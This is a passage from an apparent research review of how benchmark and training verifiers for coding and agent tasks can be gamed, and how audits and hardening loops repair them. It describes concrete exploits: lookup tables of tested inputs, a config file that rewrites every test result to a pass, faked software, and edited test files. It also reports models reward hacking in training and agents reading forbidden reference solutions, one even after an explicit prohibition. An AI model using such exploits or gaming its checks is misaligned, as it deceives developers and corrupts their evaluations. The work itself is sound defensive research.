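The chance of finding an exploit also rises with the number of attempts. With the excerpt, each of Sonnet 5.5's three runs succeeded on 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks, but 35 tasks (71%) had at least one successful run. If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding an exploit, twenty independent attempts have an 88% chance of finding at least one.

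In principle, almost any test suite with fixed inputs is hackable, because a patch can contain a table of the tested inputs and their expected results. In a later audit, Rajan's attacker used a 16-entry table of this kind for a program that rewrites queries. An auditor who publishes a hackability rate should therefore also report who attacked, what the attacker knew and how often it tried.

No row in the table matches the situation of a policy in training. A policy usually can't see the gold patch or the hidden tests, which makes exploits harder to find. But it may get many more attempts, and it receives a reward whenever an exploit works.

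Without the gold patch, Sonnet 5.5 often wrote the accepted fix by accident, or perhaps from memory. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 were the gold patch, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see the excerpt. An audit that counts every passing patch as an exploit would therefore overstate the number of exploits most when the attacker's information is most realistic.

Rajan also checked whether hackable tasks inflate the scores of ordinary models. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 tasks in its first run. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, models passed those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. But tasks that are easy to hack may also be easy to solve. Sonnet 5.5 produced a passing patch, right or wrong, on 32 tasks in that run, and the gap for all 32 is nearly the same, at 27.1 points. When Rajan pooled the three runs, hackable tasks still had higher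 scores than comparable tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass but that were not hackable (p = 0.014). That comparison depends on very few tasks, because only 4 of the 39 tasks Sonnet 5.5 could pass in any run were not hackable.

### Terminal tasks and the software that does the scoring

Test suites also supply the reward for *terminal tasks*, in which an agent works at a computer's command line, for example to install or configure software. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*) told three leading models to pass such tasks without doing the work. The models saw the task description but not the verifier's code, and they succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%). An AI judge separated the hacks from honest solutions, and the researchers found no mistakes in its decisions when they checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand.

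In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The models found three ways to fake this: installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that prints the three expected lines. A fix that blocks only one of these leaves the other two available.

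*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, puts the total at 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used set of 89 tasks, the count rose from 13 to 47. Both papers report the same three attackers and 3,632 successful hacks, so the increase presumably comes from a different way of counting tasks that appear in several collections, not from better attacks.

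*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces an auditing system called BenchJack and applies it to ten benchmarks. BenchJack mostly attacks the scoring software instead of individual tasks. A coding agent reads the evaluation code, looks for places where the software relies on something that the tested agent can change, and writes an exploit. BenchJack found 219 flaws. On nine of the ten benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, its exploits reached nearly perfect scores without solving a single task.

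The exploit for SWE-bench Verified is a nine-line configuration file. The testing program automatically loads any file with this name, and the file changes every test's recorded result to a pass. Better tests would not help, because the exploit would overwrite their results too. Wang and colleagues' rate of nearly 100% is compatible with Rajan's 22.4% because Rajan's attacker mostly looked for inputs that the tests leave out, while BenchJack exploited the lack of a barrier between the patch and the program that grades it.

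### Science tasks that an attacker could not pass

Other verifiers have held up much better. Terminal-Bench-Science grades scientific results, such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. Rajan gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 an hour per task to work out how the grader operated and try at least three kinds of attack, without reading the tests or tampering with the grading. It passed none of the 61 tasks that finished, which puts a 95% upper bound of about 5% on this attacker's success rate on similar tasks. One plausible reason is that a reconstructed map is hard to fake without doing most of the analysis.

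But a second check found grader errors that the attacker had missed. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 of the tasks, corrupted them in known ways, for instance by rescaling them or adding noise, and submitted the 780 corrupted versions to the graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One of them checks only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks to a table in which every location was "not a number". The attacking agent had finished four of these five tasks and scored zero on each. A separate attacker allowed to read the tests hacked 1 of 67 science tasks.

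### Tests that reject correct work

The best-known audits of coding benchmarks mostly found the opposite error, tests that reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

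One description, for example, asks that a diagram-drawing tool take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A correct solution that uses another name fails before any test of its behavior runs.

OpenAI's audit mainly found false negatives, where tests reject correct solutions, but Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass. OpenAI audited only tasks that its model kept failing, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the overall share of flawed tasks would be about 16%.

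SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and researchers found 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers found 249. Tests that check too little to catch incomplete work were the main problem in only 4.1% of all tasks in the first review and 9.4% in the second. Those figures may be too low because the initial screening drew partly on records of failed attempts, which don't include wrong patches that passed.

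False negatives withhold reward from good work, and when the tests are used for training, they can also favor memory of the original fix over the ability to find one. If the tests require a name that the task description doesn't give, only solutions that guess or remember the name will pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from a later version of the software.

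### Wrong work among patches that passed

To estimate how much wrong work a reward accepts in ordinary use, an auditor has to examine outputs that passed. SWE-smith, a project that creates training tasks by planting bugs in open-source software, released 5,016 records of successful attempts that it had used to train an open coding model. It kept an attempt only if the patch passed the tests, so the tests served as the reward. Rajan probed 873 of these patches, none identical to the gold patch. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the gold patch on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case that the bug report describes.

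Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 169 patches that made up that 19.4%. It judged 60 of them wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The harmless ones differed in details such as ordering or formatting. The 60 wrong patches are 6.9% of the 873 patches. A second model agreed on 56 of them and judged 32 others wrong, so the share ranges from 6.4%, counting only patches that both models judged wrong, to 10.5%, counting those that either did. One wrong patch checks for the random numbers that the tests use and looks up the answers in a table. Another removes two security checks from a login service.

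No person labelled any of these cases, and all the reviewers are Claude models, which may share blind spots. The gold patch is also an imperfect standard, since in 15 of the harmless cases the other patch followed the bug report more closely.

Rajan applied the same method to a second set of training data, from R2E-Gym, and to a public leaderboard for DeepSWE, a benchmark whose developers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch.

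| Patches that passed their tests | Number probed | Different on a case the task describes | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith training data | 873 | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| DeepSWE leaderboard, five top models | 1,344 | 40.3% | 0.9% |

Rajan found 9 wrong patches among 384 (2.3%) in a third set of training data, Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. Two did not address the reported bug but passed because the tests covered only unrelated changes that the original programmer had made at the same time.

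*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. Its system gives an AI agent a passing patch and the task description, and the agent writes tests for requirements that the patch may have missed. The system keeps a test only if the gold patch passes it. A second agent then discards tests for behavior that the description doesn't ask for. If the patch fails any remaining test, it counts as refuted. The system refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing patches across five benchmarks, including 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE.

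For DeepSWE, Yao and colleagues put the share of wrong patches at 43.5%, while Rajan puts it at 0.9%. The audits covered different models and attempts, and Rajan left out some tasks that had already been fixed or excluded, but the gap probably comes mainly from which differences each audit counts. The results from running the code are similar, since 40.3% of Rajan's patches also gave a different result on a stated requirement. Yao and colleagues count a patch as refuted if it fails a single valid test. Rajan had two models screen the 542 differing patches, and both called only 47 of them wrong. A stricter review confirmed 12 of those as wrong, found 20 harmless and could not decide on 15.

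Two of Yao and colleagues' examples show how much that category covers. In one, the program had to make a compressed file smaller, and the patch ruined the file by cutting off its end. In the other, the patch added a way to assign values to part of a list, and it failed only when the new values came from the same list. Few people would want to reward the first patch. The second violates the description, but an experienced programmer might make the same mistake. The higher figure is more relevant to a developer who wants the reward to certify complete solutions, while Rajan's count, which Rajan calls a lower bound, is more relevant to one who worries mainly about teaching a policy to cheat.

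### Repair tests that reject the right answer

The obvious way to repair a test suite that accepts a wrong patch is to add another test. Language models can write such tests easily, but their first drafts are unreliable. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for tests that would block the exploits from the first audit, then ran each test on the gold patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. One faulty test required a function that should encode special characters to decode them instead. Adding such a test to the reward would make the task impossible.

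Asking another model whether a repair works is a poor substitute for running it. In Rajan's experiment, an AI judge read the tests and decided whether each would block its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of the judge's positive verdicts by running the code, and 30 were wrong. In 14 of those cases, the test failed on the gold patch, and in the other 16 it passed on both the gold patch and the exploit, so it did not block the exploit. In the run that allows the cleanest comparison, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the code confirmed only one.

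Rajan's own software contained two bugs that caused no error messages and went unnoticed until this check. One made several repair runs use exploits from an overwritten file, so 19 of 20 exploits were not the ones that had passed the audit. The other skipped the parts of a patch that did not fit and ran the tests anyway.

Rajan now accepts a repair only if a new test, when run on both patches, passes on the gold patch and fails on the wrong one. A second pass over the SWE-smith data had raised the number of confirmed wrong patches to 324, and 290 of them now have such a test. For the other 34, no test met both conditions. This is a strong result for those 290 patches, but the two conditions don't cover other outputs. The new test could accept a slightly different exploit, or reject a correct solution that the gold patch's author didn't think of.

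Yao and colleagues' results suggest that both problems are common. They used an existing method, SWE-ABS, to strengthen the tests on three benchmarks before looking at any submitted patches. The stronger tests caught only 9.9% of the patches that audits of individual patches had refuted. Their own advance analysis caught 13.4%. When they also audited up to three patches per task and applied the resulting tests to all the others, the share rose to 72.4%. However, about half of the patches that this larger set of tests rejected had survived their individual audits. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to vague task descriptions, which allow tests for behavior that is only arguably required.

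### Hardening a verifier in rounds

Zhong and colleagues automate the search for new exploits after each repair. In their *hacker-fixer loop*, one model attacks the verifier, a second changes the verifier to block the attack, and a third tries to solve the task honestly. If the honest attempt fails, the system discards the change. Otherwise, the loop starts again with the new verifier.

On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, the loop cut the success rate of known exploits from 62% to 0%, but the final verifier also rejected every honest solution. To save computation, the researchers had replaced the model that solves tasks honestly with a single reference solution. That solution never used a standard function for loading custom code, so the loop could block the function and still accept the reference solution. After a further repair relaxed the excessive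 restrictions, the verifier accepted 98% of one model's honest attempts and still blocked all the attacks.

On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where a model made the honest attempts, a stronger attacker's success rate fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In a task about debugging a statistical program, for instance, a new check compared the program's calculations with a reference. It stopped attackers from faking the result but also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different formula.

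Repeated attacks are necessary because a patch that stops one exploit often leaves an equally easy one. When Wang and colleagues patched the benchmarks they had broken, almost all the original exploits stopped working. BenchJack then attacked the patched versions, and only four patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. After three rounds of patches and attacks, that share was below 10% on those four benchmarks, and zero on two. Most of the others had deeper faults, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process, which small code changes can't fix.

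Zeng and colleagues therefore began by moving the verifier into a separate sandbox, which received only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. They also let the attacking model read the verifier's code during hardening, so that a weak model could find flaws a stronger one might discover without help. They tested the result with Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that did the hardening. The table gives the share of its attempts that succeeded on 102 terminal tasks.

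| Verifier | Attacks without the verifier's code | Attacks with the code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| In a separate sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Final version, hardened without checks on honest solutions | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

The sandbox and the first two rounds provide most of the protection against an attacker that can't read the code. An attacker that can read it still succeeds in nearly two thirds of its attempts after 15 rounds. A developer who reported only the 12.1% would overstate how well the verifier resists a policy that learns how it works.

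The last row shows that without the checks on honest solutions, the verifier blocks a few more attacks but rejects a fifth of the honest solutions. These checks review each change, replay solutions known to be good, and try to solve the task again. Replaying old solutions is not enough by itself. One change passed all 11 replays but failed the new attempt because the sandbox no longer received a file that the new solution needed.

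Some tasks can't be repaired this way. Zhong and colleagues mention one that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. From inside the task's container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

Developers can also attack verifiers before releasing a benchmark. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a task that rewards faster cryptographic code. An early version of the verifier timed the code on repeated inputs, so an attack that stored the outputs appeared to make one function 194 times as fast, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the inputs on every timed call, which defeats any attack that reuses stored outputs.

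### What 404 hours of repair fixed

In the largest manual repair so far, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours examining the problems that AI reviewers had flagged on 200 tasks. When an engineer changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch had to solve it from the new text.

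This work greatly reduced false negatives. In one task, the instructions did not say that a program should drop the ending ".app" from a name, and no model had passed. After the engineers added the missing sentence, all five systems shown in the comparison solved it. On the repaired benchmark, the best system solves 99.4% of the tasks, so very few tests can still be rejecting all correct work.

The new version also prevents some undeserved passes. An earlier check had found that a leading model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still passed only 237 of those once the researchers blocked access. The agent now has no network access except to its own model, and its patch is graded in a fresh container. Some agents that couldn't download a piece of software had forged it, and their work passed in the container they had been using but failed in the fresh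 one.

Rajan then attacked 100 of the 642 remaining tasks, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible, and found 23 hackable. In one of these, the patch was supposed to add a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, but it rejected only the two arguments that the tests used. Another 35 tasks accepted a patch that the probes could not classify, so the true number for this attacker could be higher.

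The two results are consistent, given what the engineers repaired. The engineers had a rule against changing tests to match the instructions, and they wrote no new tests. Of the 480 affected tasks, 34 had tests that checked too little. The engineers discarded 33 of these and added a single check to the other. Most of the remaining repairs dealt with unstated requirements or faults in the grading software. The new version passes the usual check with the gold patch and an empty patch, but that check couldn't reveal the 23 hackable tasks.

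For each of the 23 hackable tasks, Rajan has since produced a test that the gold patch passes and the exploit fails. This kind of repair costs far less than paying engineers. The whole audit of Nvidia's training data cost $2.51. But the repair relies on the gold patch to define correct behavior, so it can't detect a gold patch that departs from the instructions. Dan and colleagues' engineers were paid largely to look for such mismatches. For a training set with thousands of tasks, two hours of an engineer's time per flagged task may be too expensive, and discarding doubtful tasks is the cheaper choice as long as enough good ones remain.

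## When training exploits the errors that checks miss

Even a repaired test suite will accept some wrong work, so developers also need to know how the remaining errors affect training. A short formula shows that the same error can come to dominate a policy's behavior or stay negligible, depending on what else earns a reward.

The formula has the same form as Yu and colleagues' result for training with a variety bonus, but it applies to RLHF with a KL penalty. Let π₀(z) be the starting policy's probability of writing the reply z, r(z) the reward for that reply and λ the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the average reward minus the penalty. This requires r(z) − λ ln(π(z)/π₀(z)) to be equal for all replies, and solving for π gives

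π(z) = π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/λ) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes RLHF as "exponential tilting" and warns that it can amplify the errors of a learned reward.

Suppose a wrong reply starts with a probability of 0.1% and earns a reward of 1, and λ is 0.1. Training again multiplies its weight by about 22,000. How common it becomes depends on the other replies:

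| Other rewarded replies | Wrong reply's probability after training |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Correct replies, 50% at the start, also earn 1 | 0.2% |
| Correct replies, 50% at the start, earn 1, but the wrong reply earns 1.5 | 23% |

When the wrong reply and the correct ones all receive a reward of 1, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the wrong reply stays 500 times rarer.

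The formula assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of each reply separately. This is optimistic, because a model that gets 20% of sums right can't simply switch to writing only correct answers. Suppose 10% of its replies use a trick that the verifier always accepts, and the rest are honest attempts. The formula predicts that the trick would rise to 36% of replies. But if the policy can only change how often it uses the trick, the result depends on the average rewards, which are 1 for the trick and 0.2 for honest attempts, and the trick rises to 99.7%. The result of real training is presumably somewhere in between, because the policy also gets better at sums.

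### Random errors mostly slow training down

Random errors have no pattern for a policy to exploit, and Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can tolerate many of them. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In the main experiments, with probability p, they reversed every test result for all the replies to a prompt. They scored the policy with unaltered test results on 90 other problems. Without reversals, the score averaged 0.890 late in training. With p up to 20%, the average stayed within 1 percentage point of that, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. At 40% it dropped substantially.

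Reversing a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which flips the sign of every normalized reward. If A is the normalized reward without noise and each group is reversed with probability p, the average with noise is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. At p = 20%, the average update still points in the right direction, with 60% of its usual strength.

Zhang and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* cite Plesner and colleagues for a tolerance of up to 15% noise, but Plesner and colleagues claim no general threshold. Their 95% interval at p = 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The pattern of the noise also seems to matter. At 10% noise, reversing the results of individual replies instead of whole groups gave a final score of 0.863, compared with 0.884 without noise, perhaps because it changes which replies in a group look best.

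They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. They did only one run with each judge, but the decline with the smaller judge looks much more like exploitation than noise.

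The artificial errors also changed every time the policy saw a prompt. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Zhang compared the original tests with replacements to measure how such persistent errors affect training. Zhang changed only the tests, fixed the main analysis in advance and ran each version five times. The replacement tests gave a 0.20-point advantage on new tasks, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. That bound is half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had set beforehand as the largest acceptable loss.

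An audit before training predicted where the errors would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the replacement tests. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. On tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

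Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the main model and confirmed that 47.57% of these programs were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed because of faulty replacement tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits. In two other model families, the shares of wrong programs were 45% and 63%.

False positives made up about 15% of rewarded programs at both the start and end of training. For the most frequent persistent error, all 55 programs that were actually wrong differed from one another, so the policy had not settled on a particular exploit. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. When Zhang doubled the training to 800 steps in the two other families, the errors still didn't increase, although in one family the test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

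This is the best evidence that ordinary gaps in a test suite can be tolerable, but the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short. Training also raised the main model's scores on new tasks by only 1.6 to 2.9 points in either version, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a quarter to a half of the gain. The errors might have a larger effect in a longer run that taught the policy more.

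### Habits that earn a reward on every task

Persistent errors can do far more damage when the same habit triggers them on every problem. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added chosen errors to an exact verifier. Without the added errors, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

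Random errors only delayed learning, as did a verifier that rejected correct answers in a common format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed it longer. Qwen switched to Chinese, while the other model, OLMo, repeated English words until the language detector misclassified its replies.

False positives were worse. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every reply then earned the same reward, so training stalled. When the verifier accepted any reply containing "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and did the sum as before, and its accuracy levelled off below that of the clean run. Accepting any reply containing "python" caused the collapse that Gupta and Joshi describe. The policy wrote Python code and invented the output. In one example it gave −33.0534 for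 a sum whose answer is 79.637.

The researchers explain the difference with *conditional advantage*, the average normalized true reward of the replies that contain a trigger. Suppose two of four replies are right, so the four normalized true rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A trigger phrase that appears only in the two wrong replies has a conditional advantage of −1, and one that appears in one right and one wrong reply has a conditional advantage of 0. In experiments with many three-token phrases, common phrases with a negative value led to collapse, while common phrases with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear before they did harm.

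A developer with a trusted way to score replies and a list of suspected triggers could estimate the frequency and the conditional advantage from the untrained model's replies. The overall error rate is much less useful. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, so its initial error rate was lower, yet training with it gave worse results, presumably because it steadily pushed the policy towards overestimates or underestimates.

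Using the exact verifier at one step in ten mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step.

All these triggers were artificial. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a loophole that a developer could easily leave by accident. In their tasks, a model is given descriptions of some trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and must write a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The simplest verifier applies the submitted rule to the given trains and checks the labels, so a reply that just lists the eastbound trains by name passes.

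To detect this, the researchers rename the trains and cars and apply the same reply again. A real rule still works, but a list of the old names fails. They trained two copies of a model the same way, except that one used the simple verifier and the other used the renaming check. With the simple verifier, a gap between the two measures opened midway through training and kept widening. With the renaming check, it stayed near zero. The choice of verifier therefore caused the gap, although the comparison covers only one kind of task.

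The renaming check is a metamorphic test of one property, that changing the trains' names must not change the verdict. A developer could have used it to find this loophole before training, but someone would have had to think of the property first.

### Editing the test instead of solving the puzzle

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lets a model exploit its reward by openly tampering with the test. The model is asked to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can edit both its solution file and the test file. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or make the test always return "True". The training reward depends only on the test's result, while a separate program checks the arithmetic against the original puzzle.

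Only two of the eight models trained this way learned to cheat. The other six improved at the puzzle even though the loophole was available throughout. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. As is usual, they had kept the solutions that passed the test, so about 1.2% of the examples were cheats. This time Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B came to cheat in more than 96% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did.

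The reward specification was the same in both experiments. Fewer than 200 examples of cheating had raised the formula's π₀, the probability that the policy would try the exploit. The examples also influenced how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, whereas a smaller model that had discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number. Auditing the reward specification would have revealed the loophole in both cases. To tell the safe run from the disastrous one, the developer would also have had to inspect the fine-tuning data.

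*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment and also found that a policy trained only on the test result quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a learned reward for resembling a set of demonstrations almost eliminated the cheating, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained it.

Models that learned to cheat in *Countdown-Code* also cheated on ordinary programming problems. As Zhang notes, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that learned reward hacking can generalise to broader misalignment.

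### Measuring the damage exactly

Most studies estimate the true reward with better tests or a stronger judge, which may also have errors. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids this problem by using a task whose true reward can be computed exactly. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action. Each situation has ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role, and there are only 124,416 possible situations. A program can therefore calculate the decision in every situation and find every minimal set of features that is enough to determine it.

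The true reward is an F1 score that combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of a minimal set that the explanation cites). Suppose two of ten features determine a decision. An explanation that cites only those two gets a score of 1. One that cites all ten has perfect recall but a precision of 0.2, so it gets 0.33. A weaker verifier that only checks whether the cited features are sufficient would give both explanations full marks.

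The researchers built seven kinds of weakened verifier and measured each one's *selection error* before training. This is the probability that the verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each verifier for 150 steps. The policy's true reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final values, they come from separate runs.

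| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
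| Lacks one of the access rules | about 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Exploitation is clearest with the sufficiency verifier. In one run, it scored the final policy at 0.940, although the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy was padding its explanations with irrelevant features, which the recall verifier also encouraged.

When the verifier checked only the decision, nearly every reply stated the right decision and earned the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The verifier that lacked a rule often scored explanations wrongly, but it usually ranked them correctly, and the comparison within a group of replies depends mostly on ranking.

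The result for misread features qualifies the case for tolerating noise. With ten features, a 15% error rate per feature affects about 80% of replies, even though the 15% figure is similar to the rate that later papers attribute to Plesner and colleagues. Two studies can therefore report the same noise rate but have very different amounts of corruption.

Selection error predicted the damage fairly well in these runs, once the researchers accounted for steps without a learning signal and for the direction of the error. Verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as verifiers that underrated them. But the researchers fitted this relationship after the first runs finished, and only part of it replicated when they rebuilt the experiment with different software and hardware.

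The padding returned, and the sufficiency verifier reduced the true reward in all ten replication runs, although the effect was clearly distinguishable from chance in only seven. The loss compared with training on the exact reward was also smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 in the replications, whereas it averaged 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it. Only about a third of the original loss was a fall from the starting level, and the rest was improvement that training on the exact reward produced and training with the verifier did not.

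A high selection error is therefore a good reason for developers to fix a verifier before training, but they can't use it to predict how much a particular run will lose.

### Why the results differ

The results disagree largely because the experiments involved different kinds of error. Zhang's false positives were persistent, unlike random noise, but most seem to have been specific to a task, so mishandling an edge case in one exercise brings no reward in the next. By contrast, the word "python", a list of train names, an edited test and a padded explanation are rewarded on almost every task, so each success reinforces the same habit. This explanation is an inference from comparing different experiments, none of which varied the kind of error alone. But it fits Gupta and Joshi's view that an error matters when the policy can find and reproduce it.

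An audit could sort false positives by how many tasks the same trick works on. By this standard, the configuration file that makes every SWE-bench Verified test pass is far more worrying than a patch that fails on one unusual input. An audit that counts hackable tasks could treat the two alike.

Policies also differ in how easily they can earn the reward honestly. In Zhang's main experiment, about half of the programs written during training passed both sets of tests, so the policy could often earn the reward without cheating. Egashira and colleagues' models started at 20%. In tests of trained models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels of their train tasks and 458 on the ten harder ones. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution.

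A lack of correct answers is not enough to cause exploitation, though. In Zhang's main experiment, about 12% of the groups with any passing programs had only false positives among them, so training reinforced only wrong code in those groups. The errors still didn't spread, again probably because reinforcing one faulty program had little effect on the next task.

Longer tasks should make exploitation more likely, since honest success is harder and an agent with access to files and tools has more ways to cheat. Zhang cites a study of long agent tasks in which the verification gap widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. When the Qwen team trained coding agents to fix bugs in whole projects without a monitor, the agents passed by a detected shortcut in more than a quarter of attempts. The small effect Zhang found on short functions is weak evidence about these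 longer tasks.

A stronger policy solves more tasks honestly, which reduces the advantage of cheating, but it can also find and carry out exploits that a weaker one can't. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, giving one model more preparation before reinforcement learning raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764 and the damage from 0.017 to 0.087. In *Countdown-Code*, the models that cheated most after fine-tuning were mostly larger ones, but Llama-3.1-8B resisted cheating. So a reward that was safe for one model may not be safe for its successor.

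### How often models take a planted shortcut

None of these training experiments used a frontier model. Most evidence about frontier models comes from tests of finished systems, which measure a model's propensity to take a shortcut when one is available. This propensity is closer to π₀ in the formula than to the result of training. It indicates how often a model might try an exploit at the start of further training in a similar environment.

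Researchers can reliably measure a model's propensity to hack by planting shortcuts in its environment. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added files to text-based games, some containing the solution or exploitable bugs, and used software to record any use of them. Each trajectory consisted of three games. Across 12 models, an average of 17.2% of trajectories included a hack, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models generally hacked more as the games got harder. In a separate experiment where models remembered earlier games, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again, even though its weights had not changed.

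In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. They placed the reference solution and the tests in a folder called "admin" and recorded whether the agent opened them. When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 15.9%, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. When the instruction prohibited reading the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol never opened it, but Gemini still did in 16.3% of tasks.

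The rates without a warning are open to interpretation because a notice in the folder identifies the files as reference solutions and tests but doesn't forbid reading them. Claude Opus 5 opened the tests in one task, told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The benchmark counts this as a hack, though many users would regard it differently from secret copying. Gemini's behavior after an explicit prohibition is much harder to excuse. The rates could also understate cheating, because the software detects only the planted shortcuts and would count an agent that cheated in some other way as honest.

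How often a model hacks also depends heavily on the shortcut. The same researchers tested four of their models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, the models hacked between 78% and 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, which also tests agents for reward hacking, they hacked at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often in the planted environment but least often on ImpossibleBench. To know how often a policy will try an exploit at the start of training, a developer therefore has to measure it in the training environment.
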